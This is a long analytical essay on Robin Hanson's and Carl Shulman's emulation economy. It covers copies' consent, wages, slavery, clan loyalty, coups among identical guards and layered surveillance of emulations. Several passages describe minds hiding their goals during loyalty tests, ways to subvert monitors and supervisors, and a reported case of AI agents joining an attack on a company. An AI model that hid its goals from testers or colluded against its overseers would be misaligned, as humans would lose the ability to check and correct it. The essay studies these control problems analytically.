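Hanson proposes in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. An emulation would accept that she starts with certain resources and that her life ends when she can no longer pay for it. He compares her to farmers of the past, who starved if they could not get enough food from their land. He argues that emulations with such contracts could use property rights and trade to achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. He expects some selection for people who accept these deals peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need.

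A copy cannot agree before she exists, so the emulation she is copied from has to agree for her. Suppose the emulation in Alexander's example who is always on holiday renews her agreement every morning, before her employer makes that day's 1,000 copies. By the afternoon, 1,001 people remember agreeing, but 1,000 of them are at their desks and will end that night, while the original is on a beach.

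All of them also remember agreeing on hundreds of earlier mornings and finding themselves on the beach every time. None remembers a day at the desk, because the copies who worked those days left no memories. Agreeing therefore seems perfectly safe to the emulation, but 99.9 per cent of those who remember doing it are about to end.

An honest employer would tell her this figure, but she would still have to decide whether it measures a risk to herself. If she regards all 1,001 as her future selves, she is gambling with her own life, as a recruit does by enlisting. If she regards the spurs as other people, she expects to be the survivor and is agreeing to their deaths.

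Alexander's review describes another arrangement, in which thousands of copies of one emulation pool their retirement savings. When they retire, one copy chosen at random survives with thousands of times what she could have saved alone, and the rest disappear. Consent is easier to defend here because each copy already exists when she agrees, and she knows she will very likely disappear.

A spur might also agree at 9 a.m. and change her mind by 5 p.m. If her employer ends her anyway, he is relying on force. He could let her retire instead, but a subjective year of retirement takes 8,766 hours of running. If one in 100 one-hour spurs chose it, the average running time per spur would rise from one hour to nearly 89. If only one in a million did, it would rise by less than 1 per cent. Copies of one template doing similar work would tend to decide alike, so almost none or almost all of them could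 ask to retire.

Pausing the spurs would be much cheaper. If keeping a copy in memory costs a millionth as much as running her at human speed, a calendar year of storage costs about as much as 32 seconds of running. An employer could therefore keep every one-hour spur for a year and add less than 1 per cent to the cost of each. But he would have to guard a growing archive of minds who know his business, and a paused spur gains nothing unless somebody eventually restarts her.

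### Consent given before the facts were known

The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is a useful thought experiment about consent, though as fiction it cannot show how real emulations would behave. In the story, people copy MMAcevedo, the first executable image of a human brain, and put the copies to work. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (2023) notes that the image predates the story's notorious cases of harm to uploaded minds. Each new copy therefore wakes up without knowing what people do to minds like his, and if one copy finds out and objects, the next does not know about the objection.

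A template saved in the first weeks of an emulation economy would have the same defect. Resetting to it restores the worker's willingness to work and the ignorance behind it. Her employer could tell her how he treats copies, ask her again and save a new template if she agrees. But she might refuse, so an employer who fears this has a reason to keep using the old template.

In the online discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a reader finds it odd that the people in the story repeat a "cooperation protocol" every time they start a copy, when they could run it once and save the result. The reader takes this as a sign that qntm contrived the technology to suit the plot, and that "Lena" is a parable about slavery and labour rights in which bland phrases such as "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours" conceal torture.

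In Hanson's world, an operator would probably persuade one emulation to agree, save her in that state, and make a million copies. Each copy would sincerely remember agreeing. But if the operator had lied to the original, every copy would believe the same lie, so their million agreements might be worth no more than the first one.

### Can a replaceable worker bargain?

Agreement means little if the worker is in no position to refuse. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, observes that a landlord treats a reliable tenant well partly because she would be costly to replace. An emulation would be easy to replace, since her host could copy a more productive and less fussy one. The commenter imagines a photocopier for dairy cows and asks what a cow could then negotiate for. Another commenter thinks that feudal serfs were better off, because no lord could instantly replace a serf with a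 duplicate who worked harder and loved him. Moving to another server would not help an emulation much either, because servers would never have vacancies and she would have to persuade the new owner to run her instead of one more copy of his best worker.

Hanson replies that emulations can choose between servers and leave if they dislike the arrangements. A server owner would then have about as much market power as a landlord has today, which is often very little. An owner who charged more than the market rent would lose most of his tenants.

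This is a good answer to the fear of excessive rents, but it doesn't show that a worker could get more than a subsistence wage. How much she can demand depends on the cost of replacing her. If hardware rents for 10 an hour and a replacement needs 15 minutes of briefing, replacing a spur costs about 2.50, and the employer will replace her if she holds out for more. If all the copies in a clan refuse together, the employer has to turn to the next-best clan. If that clan charges 15 an hour and the Johns do 10 per cent more work, the Johns can hold out for up to 16.50.

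Even a whole clan might lose a strike if the employer has a checkpoint from before the dispute. The employer can start a copy from that checkpoint and put it to work without mentioning the strike. The copy would be as skilled as the strikers and have no grievance yet. A veto over copying may therefore be worth more to a clan than the freedom to move. Hanson expects emulations with such a veto to feel a stronger sense of owning their existence. He also expects most of them to fear mind-theft, in which somebody runs a copy without permission, because it could lead to torture, slavery or exposed secrets.

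Savings would help too. Alexander imagines an emulation who has 10 dollars and whose hardware costs 100 dollars a year at human speed. If she slows down to a thousandth of that speed, she needs only 10 cents a year, which she can earn at 1 per cent interest. She can then run indefinitely, though she experiences only about a week every 20 years. In an economy that doubled every month, returns would presumably be far higher, and she could afford to run much faster. Even a small starting sum lets a copy turn down a bad job, which a copy who starts in debt probably cannot do. A copy's later freedom would therefore depend largely on the starting resources in Hanson's contracts.

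A third commenter on Overcoming Bias distinguishes landlords from lords. A modern landlord must obey a government, whereas a lord made the law for his tenants and could forbid them to leave. An owner with that much power could threaten emulations with torture and erasure, then copy whichever produced the most. The commenter thinks such owners would hold back only if governments stopped them or if kinder treatment were far more productive.

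A ruler who staffs his police with copies is much closer to a lord. He has good reason to forbid them to leave, because an officer who moved to a rival's server would take the ruler's codes and methods with her. A spur with an hour to live would also have little time to look for another host.

### Would slavery pay?

Hanson accepts that emulation slavery is possible but argues that low wages remove most of the profit. A slave owner saves the difference between a free worker's wage and the cost of running a slave. If hardware costs 10 an hour and free lawyers earn 100, the owner saves 90. Once competition has brought the wage down to 15, the owner saves only 5, and has to pay for guards and put up with resentful workers.

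How well this argument works depends on how far wages fall. If they settled at four times the cost of hardware, the top of Hanson's range, a free worker would earn 40, and an owner would save 30, or three-quarters of his wage bill. The first emulations would also arrive while wages were still high, so slavery would be most profitable at the beginning, when few countries would have laws to protect emulations.

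A ruler might keep slaves at a loss because he wants guards who cannot resign. Hanson writes in *Shulman On Superorgs* that emulations would need property rights to stop other emulations' copies from robbing or enslaving them. Somebody has to enforce those rights, and if the ruler's own copies staff the courts and the police, his slaves have nobody to appeal to.

### Moral objections and replies

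Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn in *AGI and Lock-in* that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise "severe ethical problems if applied to human minds". They add that AI systems might also matter morally, and that people could almost certainly do huge harm by mishandling them. They still discuss these methods, partly because unscrupulous people might use them. They think it may be possible to design AI systems that such treatment would not hurt. Emulations, however, are human minds and presumably share human fears, so that possibility offers little comfort about them.

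*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) develops the objection through an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and whenever she makes an unwelcome choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It often returns her to earlier, more productive states and uses short-lived copies of her to solve parts of problems. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

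They list ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs her, including creating, destroying, deceiving and exploiting her. They claim that anyone who makes and aligns such minds has to avoid or justify each of these wrongs, along with any that nobody has thought of yet. They don't claim that her case is typical or that nobody could treat emulations well.

Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, but they think she doesn't survive the deletion of an entire copy. The company can't easily justify the deletions as self-defence, since most of the copies it deletes have threatened nobody and it created whatever danger they pose. Bradley and Saad compare deleting them to assassinating innocent scientists because somebody might one day misuse their abilities.

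Each of Hanson's spurs comes from one adult who may have known and accepted the terms, whereas Emma is a composite and never had an original who could agree on her behalf. The more a spur's original knew about the terms, the weaker the complaint about consent becomes.

A defender could also argue that a copy's life is good on the whole and that otherwise she would have had no life at all. Bradley and Saad give three answers:

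- Companies would be unlikely to provide the good life in practice, just as most people buy cheap meat rather than meat from animals that lived well.
- Past kindness does not excuse a wrong. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that he could not justify stealing 1,000 dollars from a colleague by having once supported her pay rise.
- A benefit to one person does not make up for a wrong to somebody else.

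Two of these answers are less effective against Alexander's holiday scheme. The holidays would be cheap, because 1,000 workers share the cost of one emulation's day on the beach. Each worker also remembers the holidays as her own, so she received the benefit herself. But Schwitzgebel's point still applies, because if ending her is a serious wrong, pleasant memories do not cancel it.

Companies may argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each of them fears. Bradley and Saad also doubt that saving backups instead of deleting copies would solve the problem, because it creates more minds whose existence needs justifying, and someone would have to ensure that the backups are never destroyed.

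Some philosophers have asked whether it would be wrong to use a mind designed to want its fate. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that longs to plunge into the sun and send back data. Bradley and Saad answer that Emma's makers could not build such a wish into her from the start but would have to instil it through long training, which would wrong her before she could consent to anything. They add that it may be wrong to make a being that would gladly die for something trivial, and that any such being should have the chance to reconsider its values.

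The complaint about training applies to an employer who trains a template to accept ending, but not to one who finds people who already accept it, because those people formed that view while living ordinary lives. In either case, if ending is death, a clerk who ends after an hour of stamping permits has died for something trivial. A template who thinks of ending as forgetting would reject this description, so the objection depends on the dispute about identity.

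Deception is hard to avoid, since a loyalty test works only if the copy doesn't recognise it. The advance consent Hanson expects seems a fair answer for mild tests, much as office workers put up with surprise fire drills. It is less convincing for a test in which a guard believes she has killed an unarmed crowd. Bradley and Saad also demand stronger evidence of consent when a treatment harms someone to benefit others. We ask for stronger evidence from a person who offers a kidney to a stranger than from one who agrees to routine surgery.

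All these objections depend on an emulation having interests of her own. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and if they have no experiences, it is hard to see how deleting one could wrong her. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.2 per cent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on present evidence, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's.

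They argue that even a 1 per cent chance that ending a spur kills a person is too high to ignore, since nobody would let an airline or a drinks company impose such a risk on its customers. Either nearly all spurs matter or nearly none do, so an employer who ends a million a day is taking a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people a day, rather than killing about 10,000 for certain.

A ruler who took that risk seriously could tell his copies how many of them will end, let them refuse, and save the minds of those he stops. But a guard who may refuse to end can keep serving long after her last loyalty test, and a guard who knows when her shift will end has time to plan an escape.

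## Whom the copies are loyal to

A guard who plans an escape puts her survival above her orders, but one who accepts her own end may also disobey if she accepts it for the sake of someone or something other than the ruler. She could be loyal to her task, her clan, a cause, or the ruler himself. These loyalties usually lead to the same behaviour, so a ruler can employ copies of her for years without learning which one he depends on.

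### Four guards who pass the same tests

Suppose copies of one woman, Ruth, make up the entire palace guard. The ruler loses an election, refuses to leave, and orders the guard to arrest the members of parliament who arrive to remove him. The opposition has already promised the leaders of Ruth's clan that it will keep hiring Ruths if the guard stands aside.

A Ruth who is loyal to her task, which is to keep people without passes out of the palace, turns the members of parliament away but does not arrest them. If she is loyal to her clan, she stands aside, because thousands of other Ruths will then keep their jobs. If she serves the constitution, she arrests the ruler. Only a Ruth who is personally loyal to the ruler carries out his order.

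Any of these guards would have refused a burglar's bribe or died fighting off an assassin. To tell them apart, testers have to stage a scene in which the loyalties conflict. But if a ruler asks for a scene in which he has lost an election and refuses to leave office, his testers will probably suspect that he plans to do the same.

Guards who are loyal to their task will do it for whoever rules, so a usurper who captures the palace and keeps the same rules gets the guards too. He would also get the docile workers Caplan describes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Guards who are loyal to a cause will obey a ruler only while he seems to serve it.

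Personal loyalty suits the ruler best, but a fresh copy of a guard is loyal to the man she knew when the operator saved her. If he is a fast emulation, he may live through decades in the few weeks after that save. Resets keep only the guard from changing, so she may not think much of the man he has become.

An emulated ruler could use copies of himself as guards. Hanson expects the emulation world to favour personalities that are good at governing their own copies. The guards would share the ruler's opinions, but if what he wants most is to be in charge, each guard would want to be in charge too.

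A ruler can use copies as guards if they put the needs of one particular command hierarchy above their own lives, even if they disagree with him about religion or taxes. A reader who commented on *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that sharing values does not help if the shared value is that the individual comes first.

### Does self-sacrifice pay?

Shulman argues that superorganisms would come to make up most of the population in an unregulated market. His premise is that a group whose members accept deletion gets more work out of the same hardware. Competition then favours such groups over self-concerned emulations. He adds that copies with the same stable values can cooperate even where no law requires it. Hanson disputes every step of this argument in *Shulman On Superorgs*.

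Much of the extra output comes from ending tired copies and failed experiments without resistance from the copies. Shulman adds that the advantage grows over time if the best training methods work on only one mind. Suppose Ruth's trainers find ten methods that each raise her output by 5 per cent and do nothing for anybody else. Together these make her about 63 per cent more productive. The trainers may have had to delete thousands of Ruths trained with worse methods, so a clan that refuses deletion could fall behind even if its original was just as able.

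Hanson would rely on contracts made in advance instead of devotion. An emulation who has agreed to end when her money runs out frees her hardware just as a devoted one does. He thinks that once property rights exist, applying them within a clan would cost far less than making its members truly devoted.

This is a strong reply for firms. It helps a ruler much less, because somebody has to enforce the contract, and he would send the guards to do it. If the Ruths break their agreement, he needs either a second set of guards or guards who keep their word for some reason other than fear of a court.

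### Would competition favour the devoted?

At subsistence wages, a small advantage can decide who survives. Suppose a self-concerned emulation does work worth 11 an hour on hardware that rents for 10, while a member of a superorganism does work worth 12 on the same hardware. If the superorganism bids the rent up to 11.50, it still makes a profit, but the self-concerned emulation can no longer afford to run.

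Genes and culture have long pressed human minds to fit into loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that pushing them further, towards a hive-like "borg" team, would weaken some other quality, such as mental agility. In the example, the superorganism loses its whole advantage if devotion lowers its members' output by a twelfth. It might also innovate less if it allowed only brief copies of one mind.

The evolutionary part of this argument seems weaker for copies than for ordinary people. Our ancestors never had the chance to die for someone who shared all their memories, so such devotion could not have been selected for, and people may be capable of more of it than evolution has produced. An employer also needs to find only a few people who are already this devoted, but nobody knows whether they would be as quick-witted as their rivals.

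### Cooperation without courts

Shulman illustrates cooperation without law with a clan that limits its own numbers to keep its wages up. Suppose the Ruths have set the limit that earns the clan the most, and each earns 30 an hour on hardware that costs 10 an hour. Any Ruth who secretly runs an extra copy can gain nearly 20 an hour, but if they all do it, the wage collapses. Self-concerned Ruths need a court to stop them, while Ruths who care only about the clan's total profit will keep to the limit without one, because every secret copy lowers that profit.

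Even a selfish founder would want her copies to care about each other. Shulman imagines an emulation, A, who cares only about her own future selves and creates two copies, B and C. If B could give up one hour of running time so that C gained three, A would want her to do it, since A cares equally about both, but a selfish B would refuse. A therefore has a reason to instill this concern in her descendants, for instance by going through the necessary training herself before she splits.

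That reasoning makes the copies loyal to their clan, but it gives B and C no reason to care about a ruler from outside it. A Ruth who would give up an hour for any other Ruth may also object when the ruler ends a million of them.

Hanson points out that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Two Ruths might hear alarms at the north and south gates and each want both gates covered. If they are fresh copies in the same state with the same information, they will reason alike and run to the same gate. If each tosses a coin, they will still leave one gate unguarded half the time. They need a rule, such as sending the guard with the lower number north, and that rule would work just as well for two strangers.

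His warning about the cost of finding and removing differences in values hardly applies to a million Ruths in one job, because testers need to examine only one saved state. It matters more in a society with 50,000 kinds of job, whose workers need different experience and therefore different templates. At the earlier price of 300,000 per programme of loyalty tests, testing every template would cost 15 billion. A large economy could probably afford that, but the tests only reveal differences in values. Somebody would still have to remove those differences without damaging the workers' skills.

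Judging by history, loyalty is also hard to extend to large groups. Hanson observes that successful species and organisations often enforce strong loyalty on small scales but achieve much less on larger ones. Values are more uniform within one brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. He concludes that if copying made shared values more worthwhile, the groups that share them should grow somewhat, though not necessarily to include a whole civilisation. However, no group in history has had members who all started from the same tested state, and people in large groups disagree partly because they have led different lives.

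Shulman still has a good case for large bodies of devoted copies within one line of work, where even Hanson expects slightly better coordination. Hanson's doubts about a united civilisation are reasonable, but they do not refute Shulman's argument about markets, because many superorganisms could dominate an economy while competing with each other. To get from there to a single world order, Shulman has to add agreements between superorganisms and a way to enforce them. A ruler may not need a world order, since guarding a palace is one line of work, but he would still have to deal with clans outside the palace with their own interests.

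### Clans as political parties

In Hanson's scenario, clans are political units as well as economic ones. To stay united, they avoid having members argue or compete, and he thinks members bond better if they don't meet directly. A clan can also offer its members life coaching through a voice in their heads, based on statistics about what happened to similar copies. A guard who hears that voice on duty has a second source of orders. The ruler could block the voice, but the guard would still remember what her clan wanted when the operator saved her mind.

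An emulation's colleagues compete with her clan for her loyalty. Hanson expects most emulations to feel secure in their clan and to put more energy into identifying with their job, team and associates. In jobs that employ very large numbers of emulations, whole teams start together, end or retire together, and socialise mostly among themselves. A ruler could exploit this by mixing several clans in each team, but a group of close friends who expect to end together is also well suited to mutiny.

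Hanson is most definite about countermeasures against nepotism. He expects it to cause more trouble among clans than it does among families today, so emulations would need strong policies to suppress it. It would also make professional experts less reliable. If a Ruth certifies the safety of a bridge that other Ruths built, outsiders can't be sure how far to trust her, so Hanson expects emulations to rely less on such experts. A city can forbid Ruths to inspect each other's work, but an all-Ruth palace guard can't follow that rule because it has nobody else to do the inspecting.

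Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote in elections would work badly, presumably because a clan could win by making more copies. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him. An emulation running twice as fast as another would then have twice the votes, so a clan would gain nothing by dividing the same hardware among more copies. But officials would have to monitor everyone's speed, which Hanson calls intrusive.

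He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities. A simple example shows why they might keep shifting. Three clans with equal votes have to divide a budget of 90, and any two can outvote the third:

1. Ruth and John agree to take 45 each and leave Mary nothing.
2. Mary offers John 50 and keeps 40, so John changes sides.
3. Ruth, who now gets nothing, offers Mary an equal split, and Mary changes sides too.

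A better offer can always draw one of the two leading clans out of their coalition. Each change of coalition takes the clans time and money, and the city may have to reverse whatever the last coalition started. Hanson therefore predicts that lobbying and change will be costly.

Hanson thinks emulations may try many policies to limit this. Firms and cities would be wise not to rely too heavily on any one clan, much as industrial societies had to weaken strong family clans so that people could move between jobs and cities. He also expects some clans and cities to commit to decision markets, in which people bet on the results of each option and the bets guide the choice. That might leave coalitions less to bargain over, though they could still fight about which results to aim for.

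All this assumes that emulations form alliances of their own accord. If they were as docile as Caplan expects, clan politics would hardly exist.

Human states have long had to compete with kinship for loyalty. Myerson (2024) argues in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* that a state with a large territory needs agents who expect national leaders to reward them for putting the state above their local connections. This is awkward for a ruler who employs spurs, because a guard who ends within the hour won't be there to collect a reward. The ruler could reward her clan instead, but that would give her more reason to care about the clan.

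Kinship does not always weaken a state. In *Blood is Thicker Than Water*, Wang used tomb epitaphs to map the family networks of politicians in eleventh-century China and studied their attitudes to a state-building reform. He argues that elites whose relatives live far apart have more reason to support a strong state, which can protect all of them. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture*, a study of communities in the early People's Republic of China, argues that the benefits of kinship ties depend on the surrounding institutions. A clan with copies in every city might therefore support a strong central government, though it could still prefer a different leader.

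### When every copy makes the same mistake

A human guard who wants to join a coup has to worry about acting alone. Suppose the coup needs at least 60 of 100 guards to succeed, and a willing guard thinks each of the other 99 has a 50 per cent chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 59 of them join is less than 4 per cent, so she will probably stay at her post.

A Ruth in the same position knows that the other 99 guards began their shift in the same state of mind. If they have all seen the same evidence and it has convinced her, it has probably convinced them too. She can therefore expect the coup to succeed even though she has spoken to no one. The copies' ability to cooperate without courts works against the ruler once they have a reason to oppose him. Her inference would fail only if she had learned something the others had not.

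Bribery also becomes easier. A conspirator who needs 60 human guards has to approach them separately, and any of them may report him, but he might win over all the Ruths through a single deal with their clan.

With a stolen copy of Ruth's template, the conspirator could even use the ruler's testing methods against him. Suppose the ruler's 3,000 clean tests correctly indicated that Ruth rarely defects, and she does so in only one situation in 1,000. If the conspirator tries 3,000 equally varied situations on copies of her, he has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. He can then use it on every guard in the same state. If the ruler learns of the weakness, though, he has only one template to repair.

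Voting would not protect him any more than it did in the archivists' case, because an argument that convinces one Ruth will convince every Ruth on the panel.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents on an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on another company. The experiments ran several different models, so the finding cannot show how copies of a single mind would behave.

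### One template or ten

A ruler could protect himself by staffing his guard from ten unrelated templates in equal numbers. Suppose a given argument has a 10 per cent chance of turning any one template against him, along with all her copies, and the templates react independently. On average he loses a tenth of his guard in either case, but the risks are very different:

| Outcome | One template | Ten templates |
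|---|---|---|
| At least some guards turn | 10% | 65% |
| More than half turn | 10% | 0.015% |
| All turn | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Ten templates are far better if the danger is that a majority will seize the palace, but worse if a single guard can do the damage, for example by opening the vault where the ruler keeps his weapons. The ruler could require two guards from different templates to open it together. For any pair, the chance that both have turned is only 1 per cent. But there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two of the ten templates have turned, so he has to prevent the guards from choosing their own partners.

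The table relies heavily on the assumption of independence. If one ruler chose all ten templates using the same loyalty tests, the templates may share whatever weakness the tests missed. Some discoveries, such as proof that the ruler murdered his predecessor, would also turn almost anybody against him. If half of the 10 per cent risk comes from discoveries that would turn every template, the chance of losing more than half the guard is about 5 per cent, and hiring another 90 templates would barely reduce it.

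Templates from different countries, religions and professions would probably share fewer weaknesses. The extra testing would cost little per copy in a large force. But the ruler would employ ten clans, which could favour their own members and form coalitions against him. He might encourage them to report on each other, as rulers have often done with rival security services. That works only while each clan expects to gain more from his favour than from joining the others.

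The ten originals may be very different, but they all reason like human beings. One reader of *AGI and Lock-in* described how a shared flaw could mislead an entire civilisation, even one that tried to keep its values fixed. In the example, a civilisation of AI systems is committed to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. It makes "hedonium", matter arranged to generate pleasure efficiently. One of the systems then finds a convincing argument for a design that seems twice as efficient. The argument depends on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in the civilisation, and the new design maximises something other than pleasure. The systems that check the argument share the flaw, so they approve the design, and the civilisation abandons its goal while believing that it is pursuing it more effectively.

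Making the old design the permanent goal would prevent that particular change, but the old design may have been flawed from the start. A reader replying in the same discussion suggests repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people and AI systems review it. The reader calls the more extreme option, a ban on philosophy, a bad idea and doubts that a society could keep developing technology under one, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

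A ruler with ten templates must similarly choose whether to let the copies interpret his constitution. If he does, all ten templates may accept the same bad argument, but otherwise the copies will go on enforcing any mistakes the constitution already contains.

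## Police, inspectors and officials who can be reset

In Shulman's state, copies of one saved emulation could fill the army, the bureaucracy and the police. A ruler who fears shared mistakes could use copies of ten different emulations instead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this proposal and thinks it would first consolidate power, possibly in fewer hands.

The army would benefit a good deal from resets, because officers planning a coup need time to sound each other out, and soldiers who start every day from the same checkpoint have very little. Using a single template limits the range of talent, but Bostrom suggests starting with a versatile person and training her copies in different fields, so that one learns accounting and another electrical engineering.

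A bureaucracy would mainly gain flexibility. If officials insist on staying alive, the state has to pay for their hardware long after it needs them. A tax office whose clerks accept deletion could employ 10,000 for most of the year and a million in the week when returns are due. Applicants would also get the same ruling at every counter, because the clerks would all be copies of one template in the same mood. Any mistake would be repeated at every counter too, so the office that hears appeals should use a different template.

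### A watcher for every resident

Shulman imagines one official for each resident who is not an official. Suppose hardware rents for 10 an hour and a resident earns 15. She has 5 left after paying for her own hardware, but an official who watches her in real time costs another 10, so taxing her could not pay for the official. If wages settled at 40, the official would cost a third of what she has left.

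Spot checks need far fewer watchers than constant surveillance. Suppose each resident has a 1 per cent chance of being watched in any given hour. If ten conspirators need 20 hours of meetings to plan a coup, there is an 87 per cent chance that a watcher will observe at least one meeting. For a person who spends 20 hours building a weapon alone, the chance of being watched is only 18 per cent. A ruler can therefore guard against conspiracies with few watchers, but stopping anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, one of Shulman's examples, takes far more.

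Shulman says the same system could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Suppose parliament, the courts and the opposition all test a template for loyalty to the constitution before anyone copies her. If a president then cancels an election, her copies in every police station will refuse to help him. But parliament may later amend the constitution, and the copies have to accept the amendment. So somebody must have the power to retrain or replace the template, and whoever has it can also turn the police against parliament. The constitution could divide that power, for example by requiring all three bodies to approve each new template.

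### Who supervises the watchers

Bostrom describes a way to supervise emulations who are themselves supervisors, mainly to keep them well-motivated while engineers make them more intelligent. The engineers would try each enhancement on a few emulations, and a panel of unenhanced colleagues would check them for corruption before anyone else received it. Since emulations might hide their goals during a test, he also wants supervision to continue afterwards.

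He imagines one police officer for every two workers, one special officer for every two police officers, and so on upwards. With *N* workers, the number of supervisors is

*N*/2 + *N*/4 + *N*/8 + … = *N*,

so supervision at most doubles the cost of the hardware. More generally, if each layer is a fraction *r* of the size of the one below, the extra cost is *r*/(1 − *r*). One supervisor for every ten subordinates adds only 11 per cent. With one for every subordinate, the sum has no limit, because the watchers need as many watchers again. A ruler who wants a watcher for every resident therefore has to trust the watchers enough to supervise them more thinly, which he can do only if his loyalty tests are good.

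Each supervisor in this scheme can record everything subordinates do while staying hidden from them. The supervisor can also reward, punish, pause or delete them, reset them to an earlier state, or invite them to join a fake conspiracy. Bostrom thinks the structure might remain stable even if each layer were somewhat less intelligent than the one it supervised. A few humans with unrestricted (root) access to the computers might control the whole structure.

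He admits that the scheme sounds like a "rather horrible North Korean labor camp". To make it less horrible, he would use volunteers who can withdraw at any time, give them comfortable surroundings and time for sleep, and store anyone who is stopped, promising to restart them later in better conditions. He also doubts how well the scheme would work, because social scientists can't reliably predict revolutions even among ordinary people and every added layer can fail too.

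The layers also don't restrain whoever is at the top. A human in that position may not be able to follow events, because subordinates running at 1,000 times human speed live through about 11 months while he sleeps for eight hours.

### Searches that report only a crime

Police officers who search a house for stolen goods also see and remember the owner's letters and medicines. Many countries require a warrant partly for this reason. Hanson suggests that police spurs could study private information and report only the violations they find.

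A tax office might give a spur a list of the rules and a trader's complete accounts. She reads them in a sealed environment, reports either "paid in full" or "underpaid", and ends. The office never learns who the trader's customers are or how he spends his money. *The Age of Em* describes this idea, and *LLM-Secured Systems* proposes a similar role for language models, which would hold private data and answer limited questions about it.

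If the trader disputes the result, he can't cross-examine a spur who has ended. But if the tax office has kept her starting state and a sealed copy of the accounts, a court can repeat the search more exactly than any human police officer could, and get the same result while the trader's lawyer watches.

Repeating a spur's search can show how she reached her conclusion, but it won't correct her mistakes. Those mistakes matter because cheap, discreet searches make it tempting to search everyone. Suppose 500 of a million traders cheat, and a spur wrongly accuses one honest trader in 1,000. She will accuse about 1,000 honest traders and at most 500 cheats, so at least two-thirds of the accused will be innocent. If an unrelated template checked every accusation and made equally rare but independent mistakes, only about one honest trader would remain accused. In practice their mistakes would overlap,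 because odd but honest accounts would confuse both.

These searches protect privacy only as well as the law does. If criticising the ruler is a crime, the spur who checks a diary for mentions of stolen goods can also check it for criticism, and will report that just as discreetly. Residents also need to know what the police told her to look for. They can't ask her afterwards, so the police would have to publish her instructions and prove she received no others.

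### How the safe works

A spur who searches a trader's accounts works for the state, and the trader has to trust her. The safe that let an inventor convince a buyer without revealing her design avoids this problem, because each side sends a copy of itself. Hanson explains in *Bits Of Secrets* how the safe could work.

Suppose a minister wants the leader of the opposition to support evacuating a district. An informer has told her about a bomb, but she fears that the leader's staff would expose the informer. They could use a safe as follows:

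1. An operator copies the minister and the leader into an isolated computer, along with an independent judge.
2. The minister's copy names the informer and shows the leader's copy the file. He questions her and checks her claims against public records stored in the safe.
3. The leader's copy decides whether the evacuation is justified and answers yes or no.
4. After a period fixed in advance, the safe releases that answer, and the operator erases everything inside, including all three copies.

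The original leader has not seen the file, but he now knows what he would think if he had. The judge is there because the minister's copy might threaten to ruin the leader unless the leader's copy says yes. If the judge suspects a threat, he can void the result.

Some information still leaks out. The minister's wish to use a safe is a clue that she has a secret source. If the safe opened as soon as the copies finished, the length of the discussion would be another clue. Hanson also worries that the copies might consult unusual records, and that outsiders could work out which ones. He therefore recommends a standard running time, a standard library that the copies can search unobserved, and an answer of only one bit.

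Even one bit is risky if the two sides use the safe repeatedly, because the leader's copy remembers any plan the leader made beforehand. The plan might be for the copy to say yes if the informer's name is in the first half of an alphabetical list of residents, whatever he thinks of the evacuation. Each further session could halve the list again, so 20 sessions would be enough to pick one person out of a million. The minister therefore has to limit how often the leader can send a copy to learn about the same secret.

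To save money, Hanson also suggests letting people bet on what a safe would answer if someone ran it. The operator would then run only a small percentage of safes, and the bets could guide decisions in the other cases. This seems better suited to routine disputes than to evacuations, where few outsiders would know enough to bet sensibly.

### Who runs the hardware

Everybody who uses a safe has to trust whoever operates the computer. A dishonest operator could read the file, keep the copies instead of erasing them, or change an answer from no to yes.

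The operator could also cheat without changing what the leader's copy says. Suppose the minister has no good evidence, and each presentation of her case has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the leader. The operator runs the safe 60 times from the same starting states, with a different presentation each time. There is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the leader's copies says yes. If one does, the operator releases that answer. The leader would be wrong to treat it as his own considered opinion, even though a copy of him sincerely gave it.

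The leader could insist on a computer that neither side controls, with software that both have inspected, and send an engineer to watch it. He would also need assurance that the library inside contains no forged evidence. A minister whose department runs every computer in the country can't easily offer him any of this.

In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson says that people with direct access to the computers could read the surface of emulations' minds and end local copies. He thinks this would give them little advantage in putting down rebellions over hearing and reading everything people say and controlling their news and schooling. Rebels could still speak indirectly, and lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help them. Using tested copies as enforcers would reduce corruption and rebellion among them, and replacing them often might even reduce laziness, since a new copy would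 not yet be bored with listening to small talk.

His argument is about catching rebels, but a ruler who controls the hardware can also mislead loyal people by telling them that a safe has approved his decisions when it has not. Citizens who relied on safes to check their government might therefore be worse off than citizens who knew they had no way to check it.

### Inspectors from two rival states

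Two rival states have the same problem, but either can withdraw from an agreement. Suppose North and South agree not to develop a dangerous weapon. Each wants to inspect the other's laboratories but fears that the other's inspectors will steal its military secrets.

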